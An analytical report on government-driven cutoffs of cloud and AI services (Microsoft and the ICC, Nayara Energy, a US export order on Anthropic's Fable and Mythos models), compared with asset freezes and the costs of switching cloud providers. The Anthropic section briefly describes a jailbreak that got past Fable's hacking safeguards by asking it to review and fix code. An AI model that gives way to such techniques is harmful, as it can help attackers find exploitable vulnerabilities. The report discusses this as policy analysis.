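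Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, appeared before MPs on the UK Parliament's Business and Trade Committee on 10 February 2026 (*Oral evidence*, 2026). Microsoft later apologised to the committee for an inaccuracy in its statements about the court and asked it to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. In its corrected account, Microsoft says it was in touch with the court throughout the process that led to the disconnection and never suspended services to the court itself. It maintains that the court decided who had access. We still do not know how free the court was to decide otherwise.

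Whatever happened to Khan's mailbox, the sanctions also led suppliers to over-comply. The Associated Press found that suppliers had restricted their work for the court, which was not on any list, because they feared that the US would act against them.

This cutoff has no clear end. By July 2026 the United States had sanctioned a dozen other members of the court's staff, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio had announced a campaign against the court that would extend to organisations working with it. Aliyeva's *Microsoft ends cooperation with ICC* summarises subsequent reports by Reuters and the Wall Street Journal that Washington was preparing sanctions on the whole court, with a transition period of six to seven months. Such sanctions would remove the distinction between the court and its officials on which Microsoft's position depends. The claim that Microsoft has ended cooperation with the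 court is much less certain, because it comes from one defence lawyer quoted by TASS, the Russian state news agency.

### Nayara Energy

EU sanctions led Microsoft to cut off a customer in July 2025, at a time when European politicians were worried about cutoffs caused by the US. On 18 July the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner 49.13% owned by the Russian company Rosneft. Within days Microsoft suspended Nayara's email, Teams (its software for calls and messages) and other office programs.

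Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, complaining that it had received no notice. It argued that neither US nor Indian law required the suspension, and that Microsoft was applying EU law in a country where it had no force. India's government said it does not recognise unilateral sanctions. Microsoft restored all services shortly before a hearing, about a week after the suspension, and said it was in talks with the EU about continuity of service.

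Christakis found no public evidence that the EU told Microsoft to stop or restore the service. He thinks the sanctions listing was enough to prompt the suspension. The European Commission's guidance allows services to count as "economic resources", and Microsoft's European subsidiaries or staff may have helped serve Nayara. A company that cannot quickly separate the European part of a service from the rest has a reason to suspend all of it and look for a lawful arrangement afterwards.

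Microsoft's quick restoration of service suggests that it had gone further than the law required, since a lawful way to serve Nayara evidently existed. But an EU authority may have given permission privately, in which case the suspension could have been correct at the time. Neither Microsoft nor the EU has published a licence. Nayara also had two advantages that many customers lack, a court with power over Microsoft's Indian business and a government that openly took its side.

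Nayara lost its email, but shippers and insurers also backed away from doing business with it, and it reportedly refined less oil. Choosing a different cloud provider would not have prevented the problems with shipping, insurance and refining.

### The order on Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems.

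On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers of compute, told US officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at the company, they called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic did not. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost Fable by about 10 p.m. Customers had practically no warning, compared with a few hours for Anthropic.

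In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the licence requirement for foreign access "until further notice" and threatened criminal and civil penalties (Bloomberg, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees.

Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, although the letter did not forbid Americans to use them. It did so because the order took effect at once and, as *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains, it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It left its other models running.

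#### The government's reasons and the company's reply

Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). As the Harvard Law Review notes, he did not explain which military uses the models made possible.

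*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports a fuller account that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave in public. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the government then reluctantly imposed the controls. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as saying that the flaw allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon".

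Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the flaw in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day. It described a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix any faults, and said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. The company argued that if every such finding justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

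Anthropic later tested whether other models could do what Amazon's report described. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same.

These were Anthropic's own tests, and it had an obvious interest in the result. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position. *The Anthropic episode* (Christakis, 2026) cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading. On the public evidence, the technical case for an emergency order looks weak.

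The government may have had other evidence. The news outlet Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but it could not establish why they thought so. Anthropic said officials had never raised this with the company. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, but said the rules did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

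#### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, this time allowing a list of approved organisations to use Mythos without a licence. The permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable stayed under the original restrictions, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

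He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes him as saying the company had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on releases of these and future models, and report malicious activity.

Anthropic also added a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so the service customers regained was slightly more restrictive than before.

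The cutoff ended through negotiation before any court had ruled on it. Legion Legaltech, an American company, had filed its lawsuit only a week earlier. It told the court that the shutdown had done "existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

Christakis argues convincingly that the order was not aimed at Europe, although many European politicians described it as a kill switch that was. Officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone, including Americans. They turned to export controls, which distinguish between Americans and foreigners, because no other law could stop the release as quickly. Christakis still criticises that distinction because it shut out French and British network defenders but did not cover American criminals. The government's motive made little practical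 difference to a hospital in Lyon that had built something on Fable.

#### What carries over to rented machines

The order concerned hosted models, and nobody lost a rented server because of it. A customer who lost Fable could use one of Anthropic's weaker models the same evening, whereas a customer shut out of its virtual machines also loses access to its own programs and data, at least for a time.

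Cloud providers can also sort their customers more easily, because they have contracts and billing addresses. AWS could probably obey an order against French companies without disconnecting American ones. An order like the June letter would be much harder to obey, because even when AWS knows that a customer is a company in Ohio, it does not know the nationality of every employee the company gives a password to.

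Other features of the June case would apply to rented compute with little change. An order to one head office took effect worldwide within hours. Using several clouds gave no protection, because AWS, Google and Microsoft all sold access to Fable, and Anthropic had to restore it on each. Similarly, a company that rents Nvidia chips from three US providers remains exposed to any US order that covers all three.

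The Commerce Department treated remote access as an export, a disputed reading of the rules. Mayer Brown warns in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the same reasoning could also cover any company that offers AI products through the cloud, though a narrower reading would limit it to models with dangerous hacking abilities.

Customers learned about the June order partly because Anthropic refused an informal demand, so the government had to put the order in writing, and the press obtained the letter. A provider whose contract lets it end service at a government's request, as AWS's does, could quietly comply with an informal demand, and the customer might never find out whether a law had required the cutoff.

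### Orders, listings and the provider's own decisions

Only the Anthropic case involved a direct order to a provider. In the other cases, the government sanctioned a party and the provider decided how to respond. Sometimes the law leaves the provider little choice. Where the law is unclear, the threat of penalties pushes providers to do more than it requires.

| Case | Law or order | Who lost service | Notice | Duration and outcome | Main cause |
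|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe, 2019 | US sanctions on Venezuela's government | All users in Venezuela | About three weeks | Weeks; Adobe obtained a licence | Over-compliance |
| Amsterdam Trade Bank, 2022 | US and UK sanctions on its Russian parent | The bank | At most 16 days between the US listing and bankruptcy | Permanent; the bank failed | Effect of the listing, with some over-compliance likely |
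| Karim Khan, 2025 | US sanctions on him personally | One user at the court | Not public | No public sign that he regained the account | Effect of the listing; who acted is in dispute |
| Nayara Energy, 2025 | EU sanctions on the company | The company | None, according to Nayara | About a week; Microsoft restored service before a court hearing | Effect of the listing, probably with over-compliance |
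| Anthropic, 2026 | US export-control letter | All users of two models | Hours for Anthropic, almost none for users | 18 days to the end of the controls; negotiated | Direct order |

Anthropic's shutdown went beyond the letter's terms because it included Americans, but "over-compliance" is not quite the right word, since the company had no way to exclude only foreigners that evening. The shutdown also gave American customers a reason to object, and Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that it may also have served a political purpose.

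A provider can also withdraw or refuse service when no government measure requires it. The best-known example is Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, on which Ukraine's army relies. In 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Russian-occupied Crimea for a sea-drone attack on the Russian fleet. He said he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war, and later also cited US sanctions on Crimea. Press reports in 2025 alleged that he had also ordered existing coverage shut off in parts of southern Ukraine during a Ukrainian advance in 2022, which SpaceX disputed.

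Starlink sells internet connections, not compute, but cloud providers make similar decisions. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. It acted after a review under its terms of service, which it said prohibit the use of its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. A customer that moves to a provider in a friendlier country escapes the first country's orders, but the new provider could also withdraw service under its own terms or because its owners decide to.

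### How often cutoffs happen

Christakis wrote in 2025 that governments had very rarely caused cutoffs, and that those cutoffs were narrow and targeted. He lists a few cases, such as GitHub's restrictions on users in Iran and the suspension of some Iranian banks by SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries messages between banks. He gives no total, and there is no public register from which to calculate one.

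The United States has good reasons to keep cutoffs rare. Milward told the British MPs that the US government has an interest in continuing to export digital services, which are among the country's largest exports. Rozenshtein suggested during the Anthropic dispute that a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. The dispute ended quickly, which supports both arguments.

Still, the public cases are a poor guide to the true number. We know about Nayara because it could afford to sue in Delhi, and about Khan because he was famous. If a provider closes the account of a small trading company because of a Russian shareholder, the company may not want to publicize the reason. The count also leaves out cases in which government pressure alone was enough to restrict access. In June 2026 OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's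 request. No customers lost a service they already had, but most had to wait for the new model. Kessler told Congress the following month that AI companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate.

An average rate of withdrawal would not help most customers judge their own risk, because nearly all the customers who lost service before June 2026 had a connection to a sanctioned government, company or person. A dairy in Bavaria has no such connection and faces a much lower risk than a refiner with a Russian shareholder or a court that investigates American soldiers. European governments worry that the United States could cut off an entire allied country, which has never happened with rented compute.

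A clean record of this kind proves less than one might think. AWS began renting out computing power in 2006, about 20 years ago. If the chance of such an event had been 1% in every year, the probability of seeing none in 20 years would be

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

If the chance had been 14% a year, it would be

0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05

So the record is strong evidence against an annual risk well above 14%, but we cannot use it to distinguish a risk of 5% from one of 0.1%. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year. A breakdown in relations between two allies would raise the risk for every customer in the affected country at once, and would be hard to predict from the earlier years without a withdrawal.

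## How states reacted when assets held abroad were frozen

Cloud cutoffs are too few and too recent to show how customers behave in the long run. Governments were freezing other countries' money and gold long before cloud computing existed, and economists have measured how the owners changed what they held and where they kept it.

### Custody

Central banks hold reserves of foreign currency, bonds and gold, which they use to pay for imports, support their own currency and get through crises. They keep much of this abroad in custody, which means that one party owns an asset and another holds it. Germany's central bank, for example, owns gold bars in the vault of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. A bank deposit is slightly different in law, because the bank owes the depositor a sum of money rather than keeping particular banknotes, but the depositor depends on the bank in the same way.

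Holders accept this dependence because assets are more useful when held close to a market. Arslanalp, Eichengreen and Simpson-Bell (2023), in *Gold as International Reserves*, point out that banks that borrow gold or swap it for currency expect to find it at the Bank of England, the New York Fed or a recognised depository. A central bank that takes its gold home makes it safer from foreign governments but harder to lend or swap.

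When a government freezes an asset, it forbids the custodian to carry out the owner's instructions. The owner still owns the asset but can't sell, move or spend it. Confiscation, which transfers ownership, is much rarer, partly because international law strongly protects central bank property.

### Four freezes

In November 1979, ten days after militants seized the US embassy in Tehran, Iran announced that it would withdraw its deposits from American banks. President Carter froze them within hours, in the first use of IEEPA, the US sanctions law. The freeze covered about $12 billion, including more than $5 billion at foreign branches of US banks. In January 1981 the United States released about $8 billion in the deal that freed the embassy hostages. Iran received less than $3 billion of this in cash, because the rest went to repay or secure its bank loans.

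Venezuela lost access to the roughly 31 tonnes of gold it keeps at the Bank of England, although Britain had not sanctioned its central bank. According to Delfi's *Madurol ei lastud Inglismaa keskpangast välja võtta 1,2 miljardi dollari eest kulda*, summarising a Bloomberg report from January 2019, the Bank refused to let Nicolás Maduro's government withdraw $1.2 billion of the gold after senior US officials had lobbied London. Britain then recognised Maduro's rival, Juan Guaidó, as interim president. English courts held that they had to follow the British government's view of who was president, so Maduro's officials could not give the Bank valid instructions.

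Padinger (2026) reports in *Why Venezuela can’t access \$4 billion in gold* that US forces captured Maduro in January 2026, but his former deputy, Delcy Rodríguez, took over and Britain still did not recognise the government. Rodríguez wants the gold to pay for recovery from the earthquakes of June 2026. On 27 November, her party announced that a British official would soon visit Caracas to discuss releasing the gold. The Rio Times' *Venezuela Says UK Envoy to Visit on Gold* (2026) values the gold at about $3.6 billion and notes that only the party had announced the visit.

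Recognition also affected Afghanistan's access to its reserves. When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, the country's central bank had about $7 billion at the New York Fed. The United States did not recognise the new government and stopped it from drawing on the money. In February 2022 President Biden formally froze the reserves under IEEPA. His administration later moved half to a fund in Switzerland meant to benefit the Afghan people and left the other half in the United States, where families of victims of the September 11 attacks were suing for it.

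The largest freeze came in February 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. The EU, the United States and their allies banned transactions with Russia's central bank, which cut it off from roughly $300 billion, about half of its reserves. About €210 billion of this is in the EU, including about €185 billion at Euroclear, a Belgian company that keeps securities for banks and governments, according to Mediafax's *Încă nu există o soluție miraculoasă*. Reports often put Euroclear's holdings at €204 billion, but that figure also includes the assets of other Russians under sanctions.

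As Russia's bonds matured, Euroclear received cash that it could not pass on. It invests this cash, and most of the proceeds go to the EU for Ukraine. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's legal siege over assets continues* (2026) puts these payments at €8 billion since July 2024. Russia keeps its claim to the original sum but has lost the income. The EU used to renew the freeze every six months by unanimous vote, so any one member could have ended it. In December 2025 the EU made the freeze indefinite. EU governments have also considered using the assets themselves to finance Ukraine, but officials now favour this option least. Euroclear's chief executive, Valérie Urbain, has warned that the company would go bankrupt if the assets were transferred and it still owed Russia the matching debt.

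Obeying the EU has also cost Euroclear money. A Moscow court ordered it to pay Russia's central bank more than $250 billion in damages, and Euroclear sued in Belgium to block the ruling, according to The Moscow Times' *Euroclear Sues Russian Central Bank in Belgian Court* (2026). The central bank is suing in Brussels to have a bailiff collect documents from Euroclear's headquarters. The Brussels Times' *Russian Central Bank takes Euroclear to court seeking documents* reports that the court will hear arguments in February and March 2027. In the first nine months of 2026, Russia-related measures cost Euroclear €233 million directly, mostly money set aside for claims in Russian courts.

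### Moving dollars and data

Some states moved their assets before anyone could freeze them. In the 1950s the Soviet Union needed dollars for trade but feared that the United States would freeze its accounts in New York, as it had frozen China's in 1950. Soviet and East European banks moved dollars to two Soviet-owned banks, Moscow Narodny Bank in London and the Banque Commerciale pour l'Europe du Nord in Paris. The two banks lent the dollars out, which helped start the eurodollar market, the trade in dollars deposited outside the United States.

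Fear of a freeze was only one reason the market grew. US rules capped the interest that American banks could pay, so depositors could earn more in London. Midland Bank, a British bank with no political motive, was bidding for dollar deposits there by 1955. The Soviet move did not weaken the dollar, since Eurodollars gave people outside the United States another way to use it and large payments still passed through New York banks.

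Iran also kept dollars in London before 1979, but much of the money was at branches of American banks. Carter's freeze order applied to those banks wherever they operated. Unlike Iran, the Soviet Union had moved its dollars away from American companies as well as out of American territory.

A London branch could still offer some protection. When the United States froze Libya's assets in 1986, Bankers Trust, an American bank, refused to pay a Libyan state bank the $131 million it had on deposit in London. An English court ruled in 1987 that English law governed the account and ordered Bankers Trust to pay. Libya got its money, but it had waited more than a year and needed a court willing to rule against the American position.

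SWIFT, the bank messaging company, moved data rather than money. It used to store every message at both its data centres, in the Netherlands and Virginia. In June 2006 American newspapers revealed that the US Treasury had been subpoenaing records from the Virginia centre to trace terrorist financing. European privacy authorities objected. SWIFT then added a Swiss centre and reorganised its network, and from January 2010 it stored messages between European banks only in Europe.

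The Treasury could no longer obtain those messages by subpoena, so it had to negotiate. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement in February 2010. A second took effect that August. It requires Europol, the EU's police agency, to check each American request before SWIFT supplies any data. US investigators still get European records, but under conditions the EU helped to set.

The relocation gave no comparable protection against a cutoff. In November 2018, after the United States restored its sanctions on Iran and threatened SWIFT with penalties, SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks, even though the EU opposed the sanctions. Wherever the servers were, SWIFT's managers and member banks had too much business with the United States to ignore the threat.

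### Bringing gold home

In 2011, Venezuela's president, Hugo Chávez, ordered $11 billion of gold brought home. The government of his successor, Nicolás Maduro, later sold gold to pay for imports as the economy collapsed, but it could not use the 31 tonnes held in London.

Russia prepared more thoroughly. It bought gold, confirmed in 2021 that all of it was in Russian vaults, and cut its dollar holdings. By January 2022 its central bank held only about 11% of its reserves in dollars, with about 22% in gold and about 17% in renminbi, the Chinese currency. But about 34% was in euros, and Russia also held pounds and yen. Moving from dollars to euros would have helped against the United States acting alone, but not once the EU, Britain and Japan joined the freeze.

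Several US allies have since taken gold out of New York, which people often interpret as a move away from the dollar. The Federal Reserve note *Gold Reserve Relocations* (Weiss, 2026) tested this by comparing the moves with the dollar's share of each country's currency reserves. *Gold reserve repatriations don't mean central banks are de-dollarizing* (Hoffman, 2026) reports the results.

| Country | What it did with its gold | Dollar share of its currency reserves |
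|---|---|---|
| Germany | Brought home a fifth of its US-held gold, 2013–2017 | About 90% during the move, now above 80% |
| Netherlands | Brought home two-fifths of its US-held gold in 2014 | Little change from 83%, apart from a temporary fall to nearly 50% in 2018 |
| France | Removed all its US-held gold, 2025–2026 | Steady at 60% |
| Netherlands | Moved two-fifths of its remaining US-held gold to London in 2026 | Down 10 points, but above the 2018 low |
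| Turkey | Brought home gold from the US and Britain in 2018 | Cut sharply |
| Russia | Bought gold in the 2010s and kept it at home | Cut |

Weiss concludes that the three euro-area countries found dollar assets worth the risk. This is convincing for Germany and France but less certain for the Netherlands, whose dollar share fell by 10 points around the time of the latest move. It is too early to say whether that share will recover, as it did after 2018.

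The allies' motives are also mixed. France sold the last 129 tonnes of gold it held in New York and bought new bars in Europe, which spared it the cost of shipping, and its central bank governor denied any political reason (Ash, 2026, *Foreign Gold in New York Fed Hits 7-Decade Low*). The Dutch central bank said it wanted gold it could trade more easily in a severe crisis and mentioned "increasing geopolitical unrest" (DNB, 2026). It moved 86 tonnes from New York and Ottawa to London, so it still relied on a foreign custodian. New York and Ottawa now each hold 18.5% of Dutch gold, down from 31.3% and 19.7% respectively, according to WHIO.

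Foreign governments' gold at the New York Fed is at its lowest since 1957, but the decline began in 1974. There is no similar outflow from London, where the Bank of England's vaults hold more gold than at any time in four years. In the World Gold Council's 2026 survey of central banks, 9% had stored more gold at home in the past year and another 10% had spread their gold among more places abroad. *Gold Rush from London?* (Ash, 2026) uses these figures to argue against talk of a rush. It does so even though Ash works for a gold dealer and the council represents the mining industry, which gives both an interest in demand for gold.

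### How much reserves changed

Central banks bought an average of 473 tonnes of gold a year from 2010 to 2021, and more than 1,000 tonnes a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Investing News Network's *Gold Repatriation* (2026). Purchases slowed to 863 tonnes in 2025. The jump came in the year Russia's assets were frozen, but war in Europe and high inflation that year were also reasons to buy gold. In a 2024 survey cited in *Safe from seizure*, about a quarter of central banks named sanctions risk or expected changes in the monetary order as a factor in their gold holdings. UBS's *Gold tops global reserves, sharpening the diversification case* lists Poland among the largest buyers since 2022, with 320 tonnes, though Poland is a close US ally with little reason to fear American sanctions.

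The sharp rise in gold's price makes governments' move into gold look larger than it is. At the end of 2025 the world's official gold was worth $5.1 trillion, more than the $3.9 trillion of US government bonds that foreign governments held. Weiss (2026), in *Why Gold Didn't Actually Overtake Treasury Securities*, attributes most of the change to private investors, who pushed up the price. Five holders, including the United States, own more than half of the official gold and have bought hardly any since the 1970s. Between 2022 and April 2026 foreign governments bought nearly $200 billion more in US government bonds than they sold.

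Arslanalp and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of sanctions by comparing countries under financial sanctions from the United States, the EU, Britain or Japan, which issue the main reserve currencies, with countries that were not. They controlled for the year and for differences such as inflation, trade, public debt and domestic gold mining. Gold's share of reserves was about 2 percentage points higher under sanctions. The difference was 1 point when only one of the four imposed sanctions, which is too small to distinguish from chance, and 4 points when several did, rising to 5 among emerging and developing economies. Their explanation is that a country sanctioned by one issuer can switch to another's currency, whereas a country sanctioned by several has a stronger reason to buy gold. Russia's experience with the euro fits this explanation well.

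Sanctions still explain little about how much gold countries hold. They account for about 2% of what the model explains across all countries and about 6% among emerging and developing ones, compared with 34% for domestic gold production in the full sample. The study controls for the year but apparently not for lasting differences between countries, so part of the 2 points linked to sanctions may reflect governments that already favoured gold before anyone sanctioned them. The contrast between joint and single-issuer sanctions is also fragile, because it reverses when the study measures gold in ounces instead of as a share of reserves.

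The paper also finds that five of the ten largest annual jumps in gold's share since 2000 came within about two years of sanctions. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because three of the five cases are Belarus. Also, in two of the five, the sanctions came from neighbours (Russia in one case, South American trade blocs in the other) that could not have frozen dollars or euros in a Western bank.

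The most recent evidence on currencies is *Dynamics of the Currency Composition of Central Bank Reserves* (Gefang, Hall and Tavlas, August 2026), which covers 53 countries between 1999 and 2023. It estimates the shares of all currencies together, because a rise in one share must mean a fall in others. It compares each country with its own average and, in a second version, also removes changes common to all countries in a given year.

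| Change in share under sanctions, in percentage points (second version) | Renminbi | Dollar | Euro |
|---|---|---|---|
| US sanctions | +0.36 | −0.41 (not significant) | +0.83 (not significant) |
| EU sanctions | +0.53 | −3.09 (not significant) | −3.00 (weakly significant) |

The effect on the renminbi is small in the first year but could build up, because central banks change their reserves slowly. In the model, about 83% of a change in the renminbi's share carries over to the next year. If US sanctions stay in place, and the other currencies' shares are ignored, the eventual increase is

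0.36 ÷ (1 − 0.83) ≈ 2.1 percentage points

The estimated effect of US sanctions on the dollar is not statistically significant, but it is compatible with anything from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 2. This makes a large, immediate flight from the dollar unlikely in the countries studied.

The dollar's share of world reserves fell from 64% in 2015 to 56% in 2025. Liberty Street Economics' *Are Central Banks Moving Out of Dollar Assets?* (2026), by economists at the New York Fed, divides the decline into two parts. Some countries moved existing reserves out of dollars, and reserves grew faster in countries that keep a smaller share in dollars. For example, suppose two countries each hold $100 billion in reserves, one with 70% in dollars and the other with 30%, for a combined share of 50%. If the second country doubles its reserves and keeps 30% in dollars, the combined share falls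 to 43% without either country selling dollars.

Between 2015 and 2019 each part accounted for about half of the decline, and China and Russia made most of the deliberate shift. From 2019 to 2023, 62 countries with full data slightly increased their preference for dollars. The economists infer that nearly all of the decline came from China, Russia, Mexico and Morocco, which had stopped publishing their figures. This inference is weaker than it looks because they calculated the four countries' share as whatever was left over. Because these countries stopped publishing, studies based on published figures also miss some of the governments with most reason to fear a freeze.

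The recent decline in the dollar's share of reserves is unremarkable over a longer period. The Freedom Frequency puts the share at 79.7% in 1976, 50.6% in 1990 and 71.0% in 1999. The United States froze Iran's assets during the steepest decline, but that decline had already begun, and the share recovered in the 1990s while the United States kept the same legal power to freeze assets. The renminbi made up only 2.0% of reserves in 2025, and Arslanalp, Eichengreen and Simpson-Bell (2025), in *Our Underappreciated International Reserve System*, find that its growth has stalled. China restricts the movement of money across its borders, and its government could freeze reserves too.

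The studies suggest that governments with a specific reason to fear sanctions change their reserves, slowly and sometimes substantially, while most others hardly react. None of the studies can show how many governments would move their reserves out of dollars if the United States froze an ally's reserves, because that did not happen in the period they cover.

### How far the comparison with compute holds

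A central bank can build up reserves in good years and spend them in a crisis, but a ministry can't store up computing before a dispute because unused server time can't be saved for later. A cutoff therefore interrupts the ministry's work at once. By contrast, when Russia lost the use of half its reserves in 2022, it could keep paying for imports with its income from oil and gas.

In another respect, a cloud customer that is cut off is better off than a state whose assets are frozen. Russia can't get its €185 billion back by opening an account elsewhere, because the freeze withholds the property itself. A cloud customer loses only the use of someone else's machines and still has the money it would have spent on them. It can start again with another provider if that provider has room and can run its software. The customer's data is the only thing the provider holds in something like custody,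 and unlike gold, data can be copied and kept in two places at once.

Compute also has no neutral asset like gold, which is nobody's debt, lasts for centuries, and can be kept in a domestic vault without relying on anything from abroad. Owned hardware is the nearest equivalent, but advanced chips come from a few companies under a few governments, and they age quickly. The gold price has risen by 290% in the past decade, while AI chips from ten years ago are close to useless for training a current model. A country that brought its compute home would have to keep buying new chips, and foreign governments could restrict each purchase.

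Because of these differences, the studies' percentages, such as the 2-point rise in gold shares under sanctions, cannot be used to forecast how many customers will leave a cloud provider such as AWS. Moving a working computer system also takes far longer than selling bonds, so cloud customers may react even less than central banks did to the same fear.

The legal lessons of asset freezes apply better to cloud computing. Iran's deposits in London were exposed to US orders because American banks held them, and a French company's servers in Frankfurt are exposed in the same way if an American company runs them. Moving to a provider in an allied country would protect a customer from the US acting alone, but not from sanctions that the allies impose together, like those that froze Russia's euros. That protection may be enough for a European ministry, since its own government would have to join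 the sanctions, but it is not enough for a company with a Russian shareholder.

SWIFT is the closest precedent because it involved computers and data. Moving the storage of its European messages out of the United States took more than three years. The move ended the US government's direct access to those messages and gave the EU bargaining power, but governments could still pressure SWIFT over whom it served. A cloud customer that moves only its data can expect a similar result.

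France and Germany moved some of their gold and went on using the dollar. A cloud customer could similarly keep its US provider for daily work and prepare a tested second place to run its essential systems. This would cost more than moving gold because a standby system needs more upkeep than stored gold.

A state has to move its assets early to keep access to them. Iran announced that it would withdraw its funds before doing so, and lost access the same day. Venezuela asked for its gold only after the dispute over Maduro's presidency had begun. A cloud customer that waits to move until it is listed for sanctions may be too late even to retrieve its data.

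## What it costs to change cloud provider

A customer's switching cost is everything it pays or loses when it moves work from one provider to another. The best-known part is the charge for taking data out, because it appears on a price list. Most customers spend more on rewriting software, running two systems during the move and meeting commitments to the old provider.

### Moving 5 petabytes

Cloud providers generally let data in for free and charge an "egress fee" to send it out. Suppose a company keeps 5 petabytes (5 million gigabytes) with AWS in Frankfurt. AWS's list price per gigabyte for sending data over the internet falls as the monthly volume rises.

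| Data sent in a month | Price per gigabyte | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 terabytes | $0.09 | $900 |
| Next 40 terabytes | $0.085 | $3,400 |
| Next 100 terabytes | $0.07 | $7,000 |
| Remaining 4,850 terabytes | $0.05 | $242,500 |
| Total | | $253,800 |

Five petabytes is 40 million gigabits, so over a line that carries 10 gigabits a second the transfer takes

40,000,000 ÷ 10 = 4,000,000 seconds ≈ 46 days

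That assumes the line runs at full capacity day and night. At 80% of capacity, the transfer takes 58 days. A line ten times as fast would cut the transfer to under a week, if the systems at both ends could keep up.

The company also pays for both copies until it has checked the new one. At AWS's list prices, storing 5 petabytes in Frankfurt costs roughly $110,000 a month, so a three-month overlap costs more than the egress fee.

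Transfer time matters most to a customer that has to leave quickly. AWS ordinarily allows 30 days after a contract ends, which is enough to move about 3.2 of the 5 petabytes at 10 gigabits a second. A customer cut off at a government's request may get less time.

### Rewriting the software

A customer that rents plain virtual machines can usually run the same programs elsewhere. But many customers use services that only one provider offers, such as Amazon's DynamoDB database or Google's BigQuery system for large-scale data analysis. They must change the programs that rely on these services to make them work with a substitute. S&P Global warns that such dependencies can make work difficult or impossible to move even when the machines are interchangeable. Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running programs on many machines, can start a program on almost any cloud, but it does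 not replace the database the program needs.

Identity systems cause similar trouble. An AWS permission that lets a program read a storage folder refers to both by their AWS names. It doesn't work on Microsoft's Azure, so a customer moving there has to rewrite its permissions, sometimes thousands of them. A mistake can lock staff out or expose private data. Staff also have to learn the new provider's tools.

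If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, the $253,800 egress fee would pay for about 15 months of one engineer's time. A move that occupies ten engineers for a year would cost $2 million in labor, about eight times the fee.

Evidence from Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), suggests that egress fees are not the main obstacle to switching for most customers. One large customer quoted in the CMA's *Appendix O* said the fees might not be among its ten main considerations in a switch. Another said the main burden was time and effort. The research firm Jigsaw interviewed cloud decision-makers at 50 companies for the CMA in 2024 and heard more about technical problems than about fees. According to CIO Dive, the resulting report likened a switch to moving house or moving a business to another country. DIGIT reports that switching also took IT staff away from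 their main work and was slower and more complex than they had expected.

Customers with a lot of data gave different answers. One said moving petabytes would incur a significant fee, and another, which was leaving Google for AWS, chose which data to move partly because of the fees. The interviews may also understate the effect of fees, because a customer that gives up after estimating the engineering work never prices the transfer. The CMA's *Appendix M Egress fees analysis of customers cost scenarios* points to a similar bias in its own calculations, which compare the fees with a customer's whole cloud bill, much of which may be unrelated to the data being moved.

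The interviews also took place before AI coding agents could do much of this rewriting. The CMA expects such agents to reduce the engineering effort "at least to a degree" but gives no estimate (*Actions on cloud and business software*, 2026). If they cut the ten-engineer job to two engineers, the work would cost $400,000, and the egress fee would no longer be small by comparison.

### Commitments and licences

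Large customers often promise to spend a minimum amount over several years in return for a discount. The CMA found these agreements widespread but decided that they do not harm competition in their current form, because rivals can still make profitable offers to the same customers. But a company that has promised $3 million a year and leaves 18 months early because of a political crisis could still owe $4.5 million for services it no longer uses.

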